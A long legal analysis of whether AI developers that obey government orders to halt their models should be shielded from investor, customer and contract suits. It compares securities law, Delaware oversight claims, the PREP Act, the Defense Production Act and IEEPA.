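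Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted a confidential draft filing in June and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had moved the listing to the first half of 2027. Because the draft is confidential, OpenAI has not yet had to tell the public how a halt order could affect its business. SpaceX, which names OpenAI and Anthropic as competitors in AI, listed in June.

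Reuters reported that Anthropic's prospectus describes the June shutdown and two government actions from February. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company warned that these events might cost it material revenue. It also told investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

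These warnings make it hard for anyone who bought shares in November to claim that the company hid the risk of another halt. David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, had already told Fortune in June that anyone betting on AI companies should have expected government intervention. General warnings protect a company much less if it knew something specific and worse.

### What the company told investors

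Most suits over misleading statements rely on Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. An investor who bought or sold shares must prove four main things.

- **A material misstatement or omission.** The company said something false, or left out a fact that made its other statements misleading, and a reasonable investor would have cared. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements.
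- **Intent or recklessness.** The speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Since 1995, investors have had to state facts supporting a strong inference of this at the start of the case, before they can demand internal documents.
- **Reliance.** The investor acted on the statement. For widely traded shares, courts presume that the market price reflected it, which is what makes class actions practical.
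- **Loss.** The investor lost money because the truth came out, and not just because the share price fell.

A halt order can supply the last element. Suppose a developer tells investors that its model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, while its own tests show that it can. Nobody outside the company knows the statement is false, so the share price stays high. A year later the government orders the model off the market and publishes the test results, and the price falls from $100 to $80. Investors who bought shares during that year would have a strong claim. Their complaint would be about the false statement, so it would be the same if a newspaper had published the results.

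The claim is weaker if the government gives no reasons for the order. Lutnick's June letter, for example, revealed officials' concern to the market but did not show that Anthropic had said anything false. Some courts have held that news of a government investigation does not by itself reveal a fraud, although the news may count as revealing one if later disclosures confirm the suspicion. Investors would probably have to wait for the facts behind an unexplained order to come out.

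A short halt may also leave little to recover. Under the 1995 reform, damages cannot exceed the difference between what the investor paid and the average share price over the 90 days after the truth came out. If an investor paid $110 and the price averaged $105 over those 90 days, the investor can recover at most $5 a share, even if the price briefly dropped to $85. The forecasting firm FutureSearch modeled the June order's effect on Anthropic's expected valuation. Its pessimistic estimate recovered from about $627 billion to about $720 billion after the government lifted the controls, while its median stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are modeled values rather than trading prices, but they suggest that much of the damage from a brief halt can reverse within 90 days.

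Anthropic's listing created a second risk. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for material misstatements in the documents it uses to sell shares to the public, even if investors cannot prove that it intended to deceive them. Damages are measured from the price an investor paid, up to the offering price, which was $83. If a halt exposed such a misstatement and the shares fell to $60, buyers of the 980 million shares could claim up to $23 each, or about $22.5 billion in total, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could prove had another cause. If the shares fell only to $90, buyers could claim nothing under this section because the price would still be above the offering price.

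Promises about safety are harder to sue over than false test results. On listing day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and "will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (2026). If a halt exposed careless testing, investors could quote this in a lawsuit. But courts usually treat such statements as too general to mislead anyone, unless the speaker did not mean them at the time. The prospectus may also help the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read it as saying that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own, so it gave investors a more cautious account than Amodei's statement did. But he also thought the filing played down the danger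 considerably, as a plaintiff would argue.

OpenAI's investors could also use Rule 10b-5, because it covers private share sales. But without a public market price, each investor would normally have to prove that they relied on the false statement, which makes a class action much harder.

### A cruise line and a vaccine plant

In March 2020 a Miami newspaper published internal emails in which Norwegian Cruise Line gave its sales staff false reassurances about COVID-19 to pass on to customers, including that the virus could not survive in warm climates. Shareholders sued on 12 March, two days before US health authorities ordered cruise ships to stop sailing, arguing that the company had misled investors about its response to the virus. A federal judge in Florida dismissed the suit in April 2021, largely because the company's statements to investors, as distinct from its sales scripts, were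 either too vague to be misleading or not shown to be false.

Workers at Emergent BioSolutions' Baltimore plant contaminated Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine with material from another vaccine, ruining up to 15 million doses. The plant stopped making new vaccine material in April 2021 at the request of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Shareholders sued within days, alleging that Emergent had praised its manufacturing capacity while knowing of serious quality problems at the plant. In 2023 a federal judge in Maryland let part of the case proceed, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $40 million to settle it.

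Emergent is the closer parallel to an AI halt because the trouble began inside the company and led regulators to stop production. The shareholders did not need to argue that Emergent should have kept the plant running. The difference in outcome between the two cases fits the rule, because Emergent's investors could point to specific problems that contradicted what the company had told them. However, two cases are too few to show how often such suits succeed, and a settlement is not a finding of fraud.

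### Directors who ignored a known risk

Shareholders can also accuse directors of failing to supervise the company. This is called a *Caremark* claim, after a 1996 Delaware decision. Shareholders must show either that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or that they had such a system and consciously ignored its warnings. Carelessness is not enough. *Caremark* suits are derivative, so any damages go to the company.

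The Boeing case shows how such a claim can follow a government halt. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety, not for obeying the order. They alleged that before the first crash, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not regularly discuss the subject, and that afterward the directors treated the crash mainly as a publicity problem. The Delaware court let the case proceed in 2021, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it.

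Investors would have had a much weaker case over the June shutdown. Michael Volkov, a former federal prosecutor, told Oninvest that Anthropic's inability to identify foreign nationals was an operational failure that a well-governed company should have anticipated. Even if he was right, failing to foresee an unprecedented order falls far short of bad faith. Delaware judges dismissed a similar suit in 2022 against the directors of the software company SolarWinds, whose poor security had let hackers into its customers' systems, because the shareholders could not show that the directors had acted in bad faith.

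A second halt for the same reason would be riskier for directors. They could no longer say they had no warning, and shareholders would ask what the board had discussed since June.

### Should a statute protect firms from their investors?

Firms have a reasonable case that a liability shield should cover investor suits. A large fall in a share price often brings a lawsuit within days, whatever caused the fall. A 10% drop from Anthropic's offering price would erase about $110 billion of market value. Only some shareholders could claim, but a company facing even a small chance of losing billions may pay to settle a weak case. Its directors would also have to spend time on the suit while dealing with the emergency.

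A weak suit costs less than this suggests, though. Judges usually decide whether a securities case can proceed before the company has to hand over any documents. A 13-month case like Norwegian's is unpleasant but much cheaper than a contract dispute over fault. Some firms are also trying to protect themselves without a new statute. SpaceX requires shareholders to bring claims in a Texas court or in arbitration and forbids class actions. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) called this one of the most comprehensive systems of its kind. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* (2026) expected court challenges and warned that the company might face an unmanageable number of separate arbitrations. Anthropic probably could not copy the arbitration clause. The SEC dropped its objection to such clauses in September 2025, but Simpson Thacher (2025) pointed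 out that state law also matters, and most lawyers read a recent Delaware amendment as guaranteeing shareholders access to a court.

The argument against a broad shield is much stronger. If a statute barred every investor claim connected with a halt, investors could not sue the developer that lied about its biological-weapons tests, because the government had halted its model as too dangerous to sell. An honest developer would gain little, since it would probably win such suits without the shield. The SEC could still punish the dishonest developer, but investors would depend on the agency to bring a case and recover their money.

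Congress could instead bar only claims that fault a company for obeying the halt order. To decide whether a claim is barred, a judge would ask what the investor thinks the company should have done differently.

| The investor's complaint | What the company should have done | Does the narrow shield bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| It obeyed a binding order | Refused, or waited for a court | Yes |
| It stopped more than the order required | Kept serving some users | Only if the statute counts this as obeying |
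| It lied about its safety tests | Told the truth | No |
| Its directors ignored repeated warnings | Acted on them | No |
| It stayed silent because the order was secret | Broken the secrecy | Yes, unless it or its executives sold shares meanwhile |

The last row covers orders that forbid a company to reveal them, which present law handles badly. Investors who bought shares before the news came out would later feel cheated, but the company should not have to choose between violating the order and being sued for its silence. The protection should not cover executives who sell their shares before the news comes out, or a company that denies anything happened, because the order would not require either.

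Even a narrow shield leaves a dispute over damages. Suppose that, of the $20 fall in the biological-weapons example, $8 reflects the news about the tests and $12 reflects sales lost during the halt. The developer would argue that it owes at most $8, because the other $12 resulted from obeying the order. Investors would answer that the hidden test results made a halt likely, so the company had concealed that risk too, and some federal courts accept this kind of reasoning. The investors have the better argument where the concealed danger led to the order, because the price they paid did not reflect it. If Congress excluded the $12, a developer that deceived investors would owe them less whenever the government ordered a halt.

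## How does PREP Act immunity work, and what carries over to a halt?

PREP Act immunity begins when a federal official declares a threat to health. It then blocks nearly every private claim over the vaccines, drugs and devices that the declaration covers, including claims for lost business. A halt statute could copy how the immunity begins, which firms it protects and how it can end lawsuits early, but not the rule on which losses count, because that rule depends on someone using a medical product. The Act's exception for serious wrongdoing would also be of little use after a halt, because people who have lost only money cannot sue under it.

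### The declaration

The PREP Act's immunity provision is 42 U.S.C. § 247d–6d. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring the immunity into effect after finding that a disease or other health threat is a public health emergency, or that there is a credible risk it will become one. The Secretary does this by publishing a declaration that recommends making, testing, distributing or using certain products and states that immunity applies to those activities.

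For each product, the declaration must state the disease, the period of protection, the population, the area, and any limits on how the product is distributed. A firm can read these terms before deciding whether to take part. The Secretary may change the declaration later but may not remove protection for doses already given. Courts may not review the declaration, and states may not enforce conflicting rules about the product.

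The Secretary published the COVID-19 declaration in March 2020 and made it effective from 4 February. The federal emergency ended in May 2023, but the immunity runs until the end of 2029. In *The PREP Act*, the vaccine critic Robert Malone objects that this arrangement favors corporate interests.

The Act protects "covered persons", which means the United States, manufacturers, distributors, the officials and organisations that plan a vaccination or treatment programme, and the health workers who carry it out. Congress defined "manufacturer" to include contractors, parent companies and anyone who supplies a component, service or research tool.

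The product must be a "covered countermeasure". The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* lists four types: products for a pandemic or epidemic, "security countermeasures" (mainly treatments for exposure to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons), products that the FDA has authorised for emergency use, and certain respirators.

### Which losses count

A covered person is immune from "all claims for loss" connected with the use of the product. Congress defined loss as any type of loss, such as death, physical or mental injury, fear of such an injury, and property loss or damage, "including business interruption loss". If a restaurant closed for a month because its chef fell ill after a COVID-19 vaccination, it could not recover its lost revenue from the manufacturer.

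The loss must be "caused by, arising out of, relating to, or resulting from" someone receiving or using the product. That connection can involve the product's design, testing, manufacture, marketing or sale, so a patient cannot avoid the immunity by suing over the label instead of the injection.

The immunity has limits. For example, it should not stop a glassmaker from suing a vaccine manufacturer that does not pay for its vials, because the manufacturer would owe the money even if nobody ever received a dose.

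Undelivered vaccine is a harder case, and the one most like an AI halt, because a clinic without the vaccine it ordered is in much the same position as a software company without the model it paid for. When Emergent's Baltimore plant stopped production in 2021, any buyer left short would have lost money because people had *not* received the vaccine. On a natural reading, the Act does not protect a manufacturer from that buyer's claim.

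The Act does cover some failures to vaccinate. In *Maney v. Brown* (2024, reproduced on FindLaw), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that Oregon's governor and health director were immune from a suit by prisoners over who got the vaccine first. The federal health department had also amended its declaration in 2020 to make clear that immunity may cover a decision to withhold a scarce product from somebody. But in these cases one person misses out because another gets the dose, so there is still a link to somebody's use of the product. That link is missing when a government halts a model, because nobody uses it.

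### The exception for willful misconduct

The only exception to the immunity is a special federal lawsuit for willful misconduct. The claimant must prove that the defendant's conduct met all three parts of the definition:

1. The defendant acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose.
2. The defendant knew there was no legal or factual justification.
3. The defendant disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

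Congress made this standard stricter than negligence "in any form or recklessness". A manufacturer that skipped a safety test to save time would probably still be immune, but one that knowingly shipped contaminated doses to meet a sales target might not be. The Secretary may narrow the definition by regulation but not widen it.

The misconduct must also have caused death or a serious physical injury, meaning one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or needs treatment to prevent it. A person with a lesser injury or a business that has lost only money has no claim, even if the misconduct was willful.

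The procedure narrows the exception further. The claimant must sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., where three judges decide whether the case may go ahead. The claimant must file a sworn complaint with detailed facts for every element, along with medical records and a sworn statement in which a doctor who did not treat the victim explains why the product caused the injury. At trial the claimant needs "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not."

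Congress also restricted discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. Discovery cannot start until the defendants have had a chance to ask for dismissal and the courts have ruled on any such request and any appeal by a defendant. Even then, it may cover only matters directly related to the important issues in dispute, and the court may order a party to answer only if the likely benefit is at least equal to the burden. These limits are hard on claimants because the best evidence of what a company intended is usually in its own files.

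Two cases show how little courts have used the exception. Taylor Rose Sookra, who was 14, died in December 2021, four months after receiving Pfizer's vaccine, as Judge Millett (2026) recounts in her opinion for the D.C. Circuit. Her parents sued in New York in 2023, then had to move the case to Washington to add a willful-misconduct claim, according to the opinion as reproduced on FindLaw. A single judge dismissed the claim. In July 2026 the appeals court vacated that ruling because only a three-judge court may decide a motion to dismiss such a claim, as reported in Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Vacates COVID Vaccine PREP Act Suit Dismissal As Violating Act* (2026). After two and a half years, the parents still had no valid ruling on whether their claim could proceed.

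The other case concerned George Watts Jr., a student who died of heart inflammation. His estate's lawyer told Piper, in *Watts v. Secretary of War Update*, that the estate's suit was the first to allege willful misconduct since Congress passed the Act in 2005. The estate sued the defense secretary, not the manufacturer, and a three-judge panel dismissed the case because the government had not consented to be sued. Trial (2026), a magazine for plaintiffs' lawyers, argues that the Act gives injured people no real remedy. Its readers are lawyers who would like to bring such suits, but the two cases support its view.

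For serious injury or death, a federal compensation programme may pay instead. It does not cover business losses.

### Two further defences

Officials, programme planners and health workers cannot be found to have engaged in willful misconduct, whatever their motives, if they followed the Secretary's directions, guidelines or recommendations and reported any relevant serious injury or death to the Secretary or a health authority within seven days of discovering it. For example, a pharmacist who follows the official dosing schedule and reports a death the day after discovering it has this defence.

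Manufacturers and distributors have a different defence for conduct that federal health or drug law regulates. That conduct does not count as willful misconduct unless the government has brought an enforcement action over it and obtained a penalty or other remedy, such as a conviction, an injunction or a recall. If the government never brings an enforcement action, victims cannot sue over the conduct, however strong their evidence. If it does bring one, a private suit has to wait while the action is pending.

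### Broken promises and false advertising

In November 2020, Brianne Dressen took part in a trial of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine and suffered debilitating injuries. The company's consent form had promised to pay the medical costs of injuries caused by the vaccine, but also warned that federal law might limit her right to sue. AstraZeneca refused to pay, and she sued for breach of contract. The trial judge let the case proceed because her claim was based on the company's broken promise rather than on the injury from the vaccine.

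On 23 July 2026, the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit disagreed. In *Dressen v. AstraZeneca AB*, Judge Hartz (2026) held that "all claims for loss" includes contract claims. He pointed out that businesses regularly recover business interruption losses, for example from their insurers, without alleging any wrongful injury. Two months before passing the PREP Act, Congress had given gun manufacturers an immunity that expressly left out certain contract claims, so it knew how to make that exception. On causation, he held it was enough that without the vaccine, Dressen would have had no loss to claim for, even though the broken promise was also a cause, because a loss can have several causes.

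Dressen argued that this reading would take her contract rights without compensation, in violation of the Fifth Amendment. Hartz answered that the government had taken nothing for its own use and had only cancelled a private obligation. If other courts agree, Congress could cancel customers' claims over an AI halt without having to compensate them.

AstraZeneca could still lose, because the appeals court told the trial judge to decide whether a company can give up its immunity by contract and whether AstraZeneca did so in the consent form. Arnold & Porter (2026), the law firm that represented AstraZeneca, described the immunity's scope as a question of first impression, meaning the court had no earlier ruling of its own to follow. The North Carolina Supreme Court read "loss" more narrowly in 2025, when it allowed a mother and son to bring claims under the state constitution over a vaccination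 without consent, but Hartz found its reasoning unpersuasive.

Claims of consumer deception have mostly failed too. In *State of Texas v. Pfizer, Inc* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed a suit accusing Pfizer of misrepresenting how well its vaccine worked. The court gave three grounds in a two-page order: Pfizer was immune, federal law overrode the state's claims, and Pfizer had not made its statements in connection with any trade or consumer transaction.

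The order gives almost no reasoning and mostly adopts Pfizer's briefs, which Bexis (2025) summarises on a blog for lawyers who defend drug companies. Texas had argued that the immunity covers only personal injury and that a state suing under its consumer law does not have to prove a loss. Pfizer replied that "any type of loss" is not limited to injuries and that Texas was asking for damages and restitution, which presuppose a loss. Texas also warned that Pfizer's reading would let a company falsely claim that its vaccine cured cancer. Pfizer answered that the declaration did not cover cancer and that the federal government could still act against false claims.

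This is weak authority for applying the immunity to fraud, because the judge had two other reasons to dismiss. Texas appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Texas v. Pfizer Inc* (2025), a case page from a business group that supports Pfizer, still listed the appeal as pending in July 2026. A federal judge sent Kansas's similar suit against Pfizer back to state court in 2025, according to Legal Newsline's *Kansas Attorney General wins first battle in lawsuit against Pfizer* (2025), which reproduces the state attorney general's account.

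Private claimants have also lost. A Walmart pharmacist vaccinated a 15-year-old girl without the parental consent that Kansas law required. Her mother sued for battery, negligence and consumer-law violations, among other claims, according to Illinois Lawyer Now's *All Claims Means All* (2023). The Kansas Court of Appeals held that the Act barred all of her claims.

The Ninth Circuit went further in a 2026 case about a Pasadena police employee whom the city had put on unpaid leave for refusing COVID-19 tests and masks. It held that causation depends on the type of injury, not the legal theory, according to National Law Review's *PREP Act Bars Employee’s Challenge To City’s COVID-19 Testing And Masking Policy*. The city was immune from all of his claims, including those for property injuries.

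That leaves the federal government as the main check on a dishonest manufacturer, since the Act does not limit its powers. But the government may not want to act. A former director at a company that ran part of Pfizer's vaccine trial sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it. *5th Circ. Backs Feds' Toss Of Relator's Pfizer Vaccine Suit* (Berg, 2026) reported that the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of her case on 13 November 2026, after the government argued that the case conflicted with public health policy.

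### Attempts to repeal the Act

Two Republican congressmen, Thomas Massie and Paul Gosar, introduced the *PREP Repeal Act* in July 2025. It would abolish the immunity and the compensation fund and would apply to pending lawsuits, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 4388 (119th) Bill Overview*. The bill was still in committee in June 2026.

U.S. Senators Rand Paul and Mike Lee introduced the *End the Vaccine Carveout Act* in February 2026. The bill mainly covers routine vaccines, which have a separate compensation system, but it would also remove PREP Act protection from COVID-19 vaccines, according to The Gold Report's *Republicans Move to End Vaccine Makers’ Longstanding Legal Immunity*. Public health experts warned that the bill could severely reduce vaccine production and distribution, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mike Lee and Rand Paul aim to repeal vaccine maker liability shield*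 (2026).

A more modest bill has support from both parties. *Rep. Smucker Introduces Legislation to Modernize Vaccine Injury Compensation* describes a plan by Rep. Lloyd Smucker, co-led by the Democrat Lloyd Doggett, to move COVID-19 claims into the compensation system for routine vaccines.

These bills show how far a firm could rely on immunity for obeying an AI halt order. The Secretary cannot withdraw protection for past conduct, but Massie's bill shows that members of Congress are willing to try. If Congress withdrew the immunity retroactively, a developer that obeyed a halt order one year could be sued for it the next.

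### What a halt statute could copy

Several parts of the Act would need only small changes.

| PREP Act | Equivalent for a halt |
|---|---|
| The declaration lists the products, diseases, dates, population and area | A public notice lists the models, the required steps, the affected users and an end date |
| Contractors, suppliers and distributors are immune as well as the manufacturer | Cloud providers and resellers are immune even if the order went only to the developer |
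| After the declaration ends, firms get extra time to dispose of products | After the order ends, firms get extra time to restart the service safely |
| A health worker who reasonably but wrongly thought a patient was in the covered group stays immune | A developer that reasonably but wrongly cut off too many users stays immune |

A public notice would have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic's customers had to rely on the company's account of a private letter. A halt statute could let the government leave certain sensitive information out of the notice, as the PREP Act lets the Secretary do with a declaration.

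The PREP Act's ban on court review is less suited to a halt. A PREP Act declaration only recommends actions, so few firms would want to challenge it, but a halt order can shut down a firm's main product. Congress could let courts review the order and still protect firms that obeyed it before the ruling, as contract law already does.

The reasonable-belief rule in the last row would not quite have covered Anthropic, which was unable to tell who its users were rather than mistaken about them. A halt statute would have to expressly protect shutdowns made for that reason, but only while the firm had no workable way to separate its users.

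The defence for following directions would help with the same problem. Anthropic could have asked Lutnick whether it might keep serving customers who proved their citizenship. If he had said no in writing, a customer could hardly have blamed Anthropic for obeying. The PREP Act gives this defence to health workers and planners but not to manufacturers. In a halt, though, the developer carries out the government's instructions, so its position is closer to the pharmacist's than to Pfizer's. Congress would also have to decide whether to keep the word "recommendations", since keeping it would extend the defence to firms that agreed to a voluntary request.

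The manufacturers' defence would work badly for halt orders if Congress copied it. The PREP Act counts a mandatory recall as an enforcement action if the manufacturer had refused to recall the product voluntarily. A halt order is much like a mandatory recall. If it counted as an enforcement action, a developer could lose its defence because of the order it was obeying.

Companies would probably value the certainty of immunity most. Because the Act makes them "immune from suit", not just from damages, a company that loses a motion based on its immunity can appeal at once. A halted developer could use the same right in a dispute over fault. But immunity does not always end a case quickly. Dressen sued AstraZeneca in 2024, and more than two years later the courts still had to decide whether the company had waived its immunity. AI developers that have promised large customers refunds or service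 credits could also face the argument that they waived immunity, so a halt statute should specify whether such promises remain binding.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest drafting problem is the causal link between the protected conduct and the claim. The PREP Act ties immunity to the use of a countermeasure, and Congress would have to tie it to compliance with a halt order instead. If it kept the rest of the wording, the immunity could block claims that have little to do with compliance.

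Without the halt, the share price of the developer that lied to investors about its biological-weapons tests would not have fallen, so the investors' loss has the link required by the *Dressen* test. Arguing that they were suing over a lie would not help the investors, because the legal theory behind a claim does not matter under the Ninth Circuit's approach in the Pasadena case.

The $370 million bill for idle computing capacity raises a similar problem. The developer could argue that it would have paid if the halt had not cut off its revenue. That argument would fail under an ordinary immunity from damages, but it might not under PREP Act wording. Hartz was willing to assume that AstraZeneca might not even have to pay the $125 it had promised for each study visit. The narrow protection suggested for investor suits would avoid both problems because it bars only claims that a firm was wrong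 to obey.

The exception for willful misconduct does not fit a halt either. A developer might fake a safety report to provoke a halt order and escape an unprofitable contract, but its customers could not use the exception because they would have lost only money. Perhaps only people physically harmed by the loss of the service could use it, such as hospital patients whose doctors were relying on the model.

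The case for immunity is also different. In a health emergency, the government wants companies to do something risky that they are free to refuse, and immunity is part of what it offers in return. Hartz wrote that nothing would make them flinch faster than "the specter of financial ruin" from lawsuits, and the Connecticut Supreme Court described the Act's purpose in similar terms in a passage that Bexis (2024) quotes. A firm under a halt order has to stop doing something and faces penalties if it refuses, so the government does not need to persuade it to take part, though the government may still want it to obey faster or more fully.

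An immunity would also add much less protection for a halted developer than the PREP Act adds for a vaccine manufacturer. Existing law and the developer's own contracts already protect it in most cases, whereas a manufacturer without the PREP Act generally could not defeat an injury claim by showing that the government had recommended its product.

A developer that was not at fault has a better moral claim to protection than a company that volunteers. Pfizer chose to make vaccines and earned money by doing so, whereas a developer cannot decline a halt order and earns nothing by obeying. However, the developer's customers had no choice about the halt either.

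## How do other laws protect firms that obey government orders?

Several laws are closer precedents for a halt order than the PREP Act, because they protect firms for obeying the government rather than for supplying a product. The best model is section 707 of the Defense Production Act, which bars damages against anyone for following an order under that Act, even if a court later strikes the order down. Section 707 would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026, because Lutnick relied on export-control law, and the statute behind it appears to contain no such protection.

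### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the President allocate scarce materials and facilities and require companies to fill defence orders before any others. A factory that fills an order for tanks first will deliver late to another customer, and Section 707 deals with the suit that customer might bring.

A provision in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title bars damages and penalties for any act or failure to act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order, rule or regulation under the Act. The protection continues even if a court or another authority later declares the order invalid. Congress did not require good faith or make an exception for negligence or willful misconduct.

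Congress widened the section in 1952 by deleting "his" from the phrase "his compliance". The original wording did not protect a firm that broke a contract because somebody else had obeyed an order. Days, Hunger and colleagues, in *Brief for the United States*, written when they represented the government before the Supreme Court, quote the Senate committee's explanation that it wanted to protect a contractor whose supplier could not ship parts because of a government order. Leaving out "his" would also suit an AI law, because the protection would then cover cloud platforms and software companies that received no order themselves.

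The committee also admitted that ordinary contract doctrines would excuse many of the same firms, but it wanted the section anyway to encourage people to comply. Roughly the same argument applies to compliance immunity in AI, since a developer that was not at fault would usually win without it.

Suppose the President ordered a cloud company to run the military's computing jobs first, and the company had to interrupt a developer's training run. Section 707 would protect the cloud company from damages claims by the developer, and the developer from claims by customers waiting for the new model. It probably would not cancel the developer's computing bill, which is a debt rather than damages. The power to set priorities is an awkward basis for an order that only switches a model off, so a halt statute would need its own version of Section 707.

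#### Which claims section 707 bars

Courts have read the words "directly or indirectly" narrowly, although they could cover almost anything. The main dispute was about Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam. Veterans sued the manufacturers over illnesses they blamed on dioxin, a contaminant in the herbicide. The manufacturers argued that section 707 protected them because the government had ordered production under the Act. They settled on the eve of trial in 1984 for $180 million, of which Hercules paid about $18.8 million and Thompson about $3.1 million. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, rejected the section 707 argument when he approved the settlement.

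Days and colleagues defended Weinstein's reading. They argued that Congress meant to remove only the special risk created by an order to put the government first, which is that the firm will have to break its promises to other customers. A dangerous product can injure people whether or not the government's order took priority over anyone else's. This was one party's argument, but the federal appeals court in the case had already accepted it, and another appeals court had refused to let Hercules use section 707 against claims under environmental law.

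Some defence lawyers still disagree. *Defending the Producers* argues that the section should protect manufacturers from product-injury claims when the government compelled production, but concedes that no court has explicitly held this. Bloomberg Law's *Litigation Risks Related to the Defense Production Act* (2020) called the extent of the immunity uncertain.

Courts have therefore kept immunity for complying with an order separate from immunity for the underlying harm, although the text does not clearly distinguish them. A halt statute should distinguish them expressly. The Tenth Circuit read the PREP Act's "all claims for loss" very broadly in *Dressen*, and another court could read "directly or indirectly" the same way.

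#### Why a defence is not an indemnity

After settling, Hercules and Thompson sued the government for reimbursement. Thompson argued that because the government had forced it to make Agent Orange, section 707 implied a promise to reimburse it. The Supreme Court ruled against both companies in *Hercules v. United States* (1996). Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that the section provides immunity, not indemnity, so giving a firm a defence does not imply a promise to cover its losses. The Court left open exactly which claims the section bars.

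Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, dissented. He would have let the companies try to prove that the government had implicitly agreed to bear the cost, given how much control it had over the product. That argument is plainly fair, but Days and colleagues had two good answers. Federal officials may not commit money that Congress has not authorised them to spend, so a court should hesitate to infer an unlimited, unwritten promise. Automatic reimbursement would also give manufacturers less reason to work carefully and to warn the government of dangers they knew about.

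An AI developer that paid a customer $50 million to settle a suit over a halt could not recover the money from the government unless the statute included an indemnity. By settling, it would also give up the chance to win the suit on its immunity. Thompson's settlement likewise ended its chance to appeal Weinstein's ruling.

#### Informal requests

Section 707 refers to a "rule, regulation, or order", but *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976) extended its protection to informal government requests. McDonnell Douglas had delivered jets late to Eastern during the Vietnam War and blamed military demand. Officials had often asked suppliers to put military work first without issuing formal priority orders. The trial judge did not let the jury treat those requests as an excuse, and the jury awarded Eastern about $24.5 million.

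The Fifth Circuit ordered a new trial, reasoning that the government could have compelled the same result and that a supplier should not lose its protection by cooperating before officials used that power. The contract also excused delays caused by government priorities, and the court held that a party can rely on an event its contract names even if the event was foreseeable. That holding is reassuring for AI developers whose contracts now name government action.

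On this reasoning, a developer that agreed to a "voluntary" request to withdraw a model might have some protection if the official who asked could have ordered it. Relying on this would be risky because the decision is 50 years old, comes from one regional court, and concerned a well-known wartime programme of military priorities. An official who phones a developer about a new model may have no clear power to halt it.

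The Department of Energy's regulation for emergency energy supplies (eCFR) is worded more broadly. It protects a person who complies with the regulation "or an official action", even if that action later proves invalid. This wording avoids some disputes over whether a letter or phone call counts as an order. But it also makes it easier for a firm to claim protection for something an official merely encouraged, so a halt statute that borrowed it should require officials to put instructions in writing within a day or so.

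#### Agreements between companies

Section 708 instead covers companies that agree among themselves to do something the government thinks necessary for national defence. If several AI developers agreed to pause training, rivals or customers might accuse them of illegally agreeing to restrict output. Section 708 gives participants in an approved agreement a defence to antitrust claims and, under subsection (o), to contract claims.

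The contract defence applies when the predominant cause of the breach was "action taken during an emergency" to carry out an approved agreement. That is a stricter causal test than section 707's "directly or indirectly". The firm must still limit the other side's damages as far as possible. A developer that paused one model would have to offer its customers an older one if it was free to do so.

For an agreement to be approved, the official in charge must certify that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose. The government must publish notice at least seven days before any meeting to develop an agreement. The antitrust defence also requires that the President or a designee authorised and actively supervised the agreement, and that the companies prove they kept within its terms. They lose that defence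 if the claimant shows that they acted in order to violate antitrust law.

None of this could happen in 90 minutes, so developers would have to negotiate a pause agreement in advance and use it when an emergency came. Section 708 would allow this, because an approved agreement lasts five years and the government can renew it. A developer that simply agreed to an official's request would have no defence under the section.

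#### Whether the Act is still in force

The Act's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, which it has recently done for a few months at a time. Section 2004 of the latest spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). About seven weeks later he invoked the Act to finance oil production, as The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported. A pending bill would extend the powers by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

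Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that sections 707 and 708 do not expire with the rest of the Act. If the President's power to set priorities lapsed, a firm that had obeyed an earlier order would keep its defence. A temporary halt statute should work the same way, because contract suits often begin years after the event, and a developer would still need immunity after the emergency ended.

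### The emergency economic powers clause

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis of most American sanctions. Once the President declares an emergency over a threat that comes entirely or largely from abroad, the Act lets him restrict transactions in which foreign countries or their nationals have an interest. The provision that protects firms, 50 U.S.C. § 1702(a)(3), has two parts.

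Under the first, complying with a "regulation, instruction, or direction" is a "full acquittance and discharge" of the person's obligation, to the extent that they complied. Under the second, no court may hold anyone liable for what they did or omitted to do in good faith "pursuant to and in reliance on" the Act or an instruction under it.

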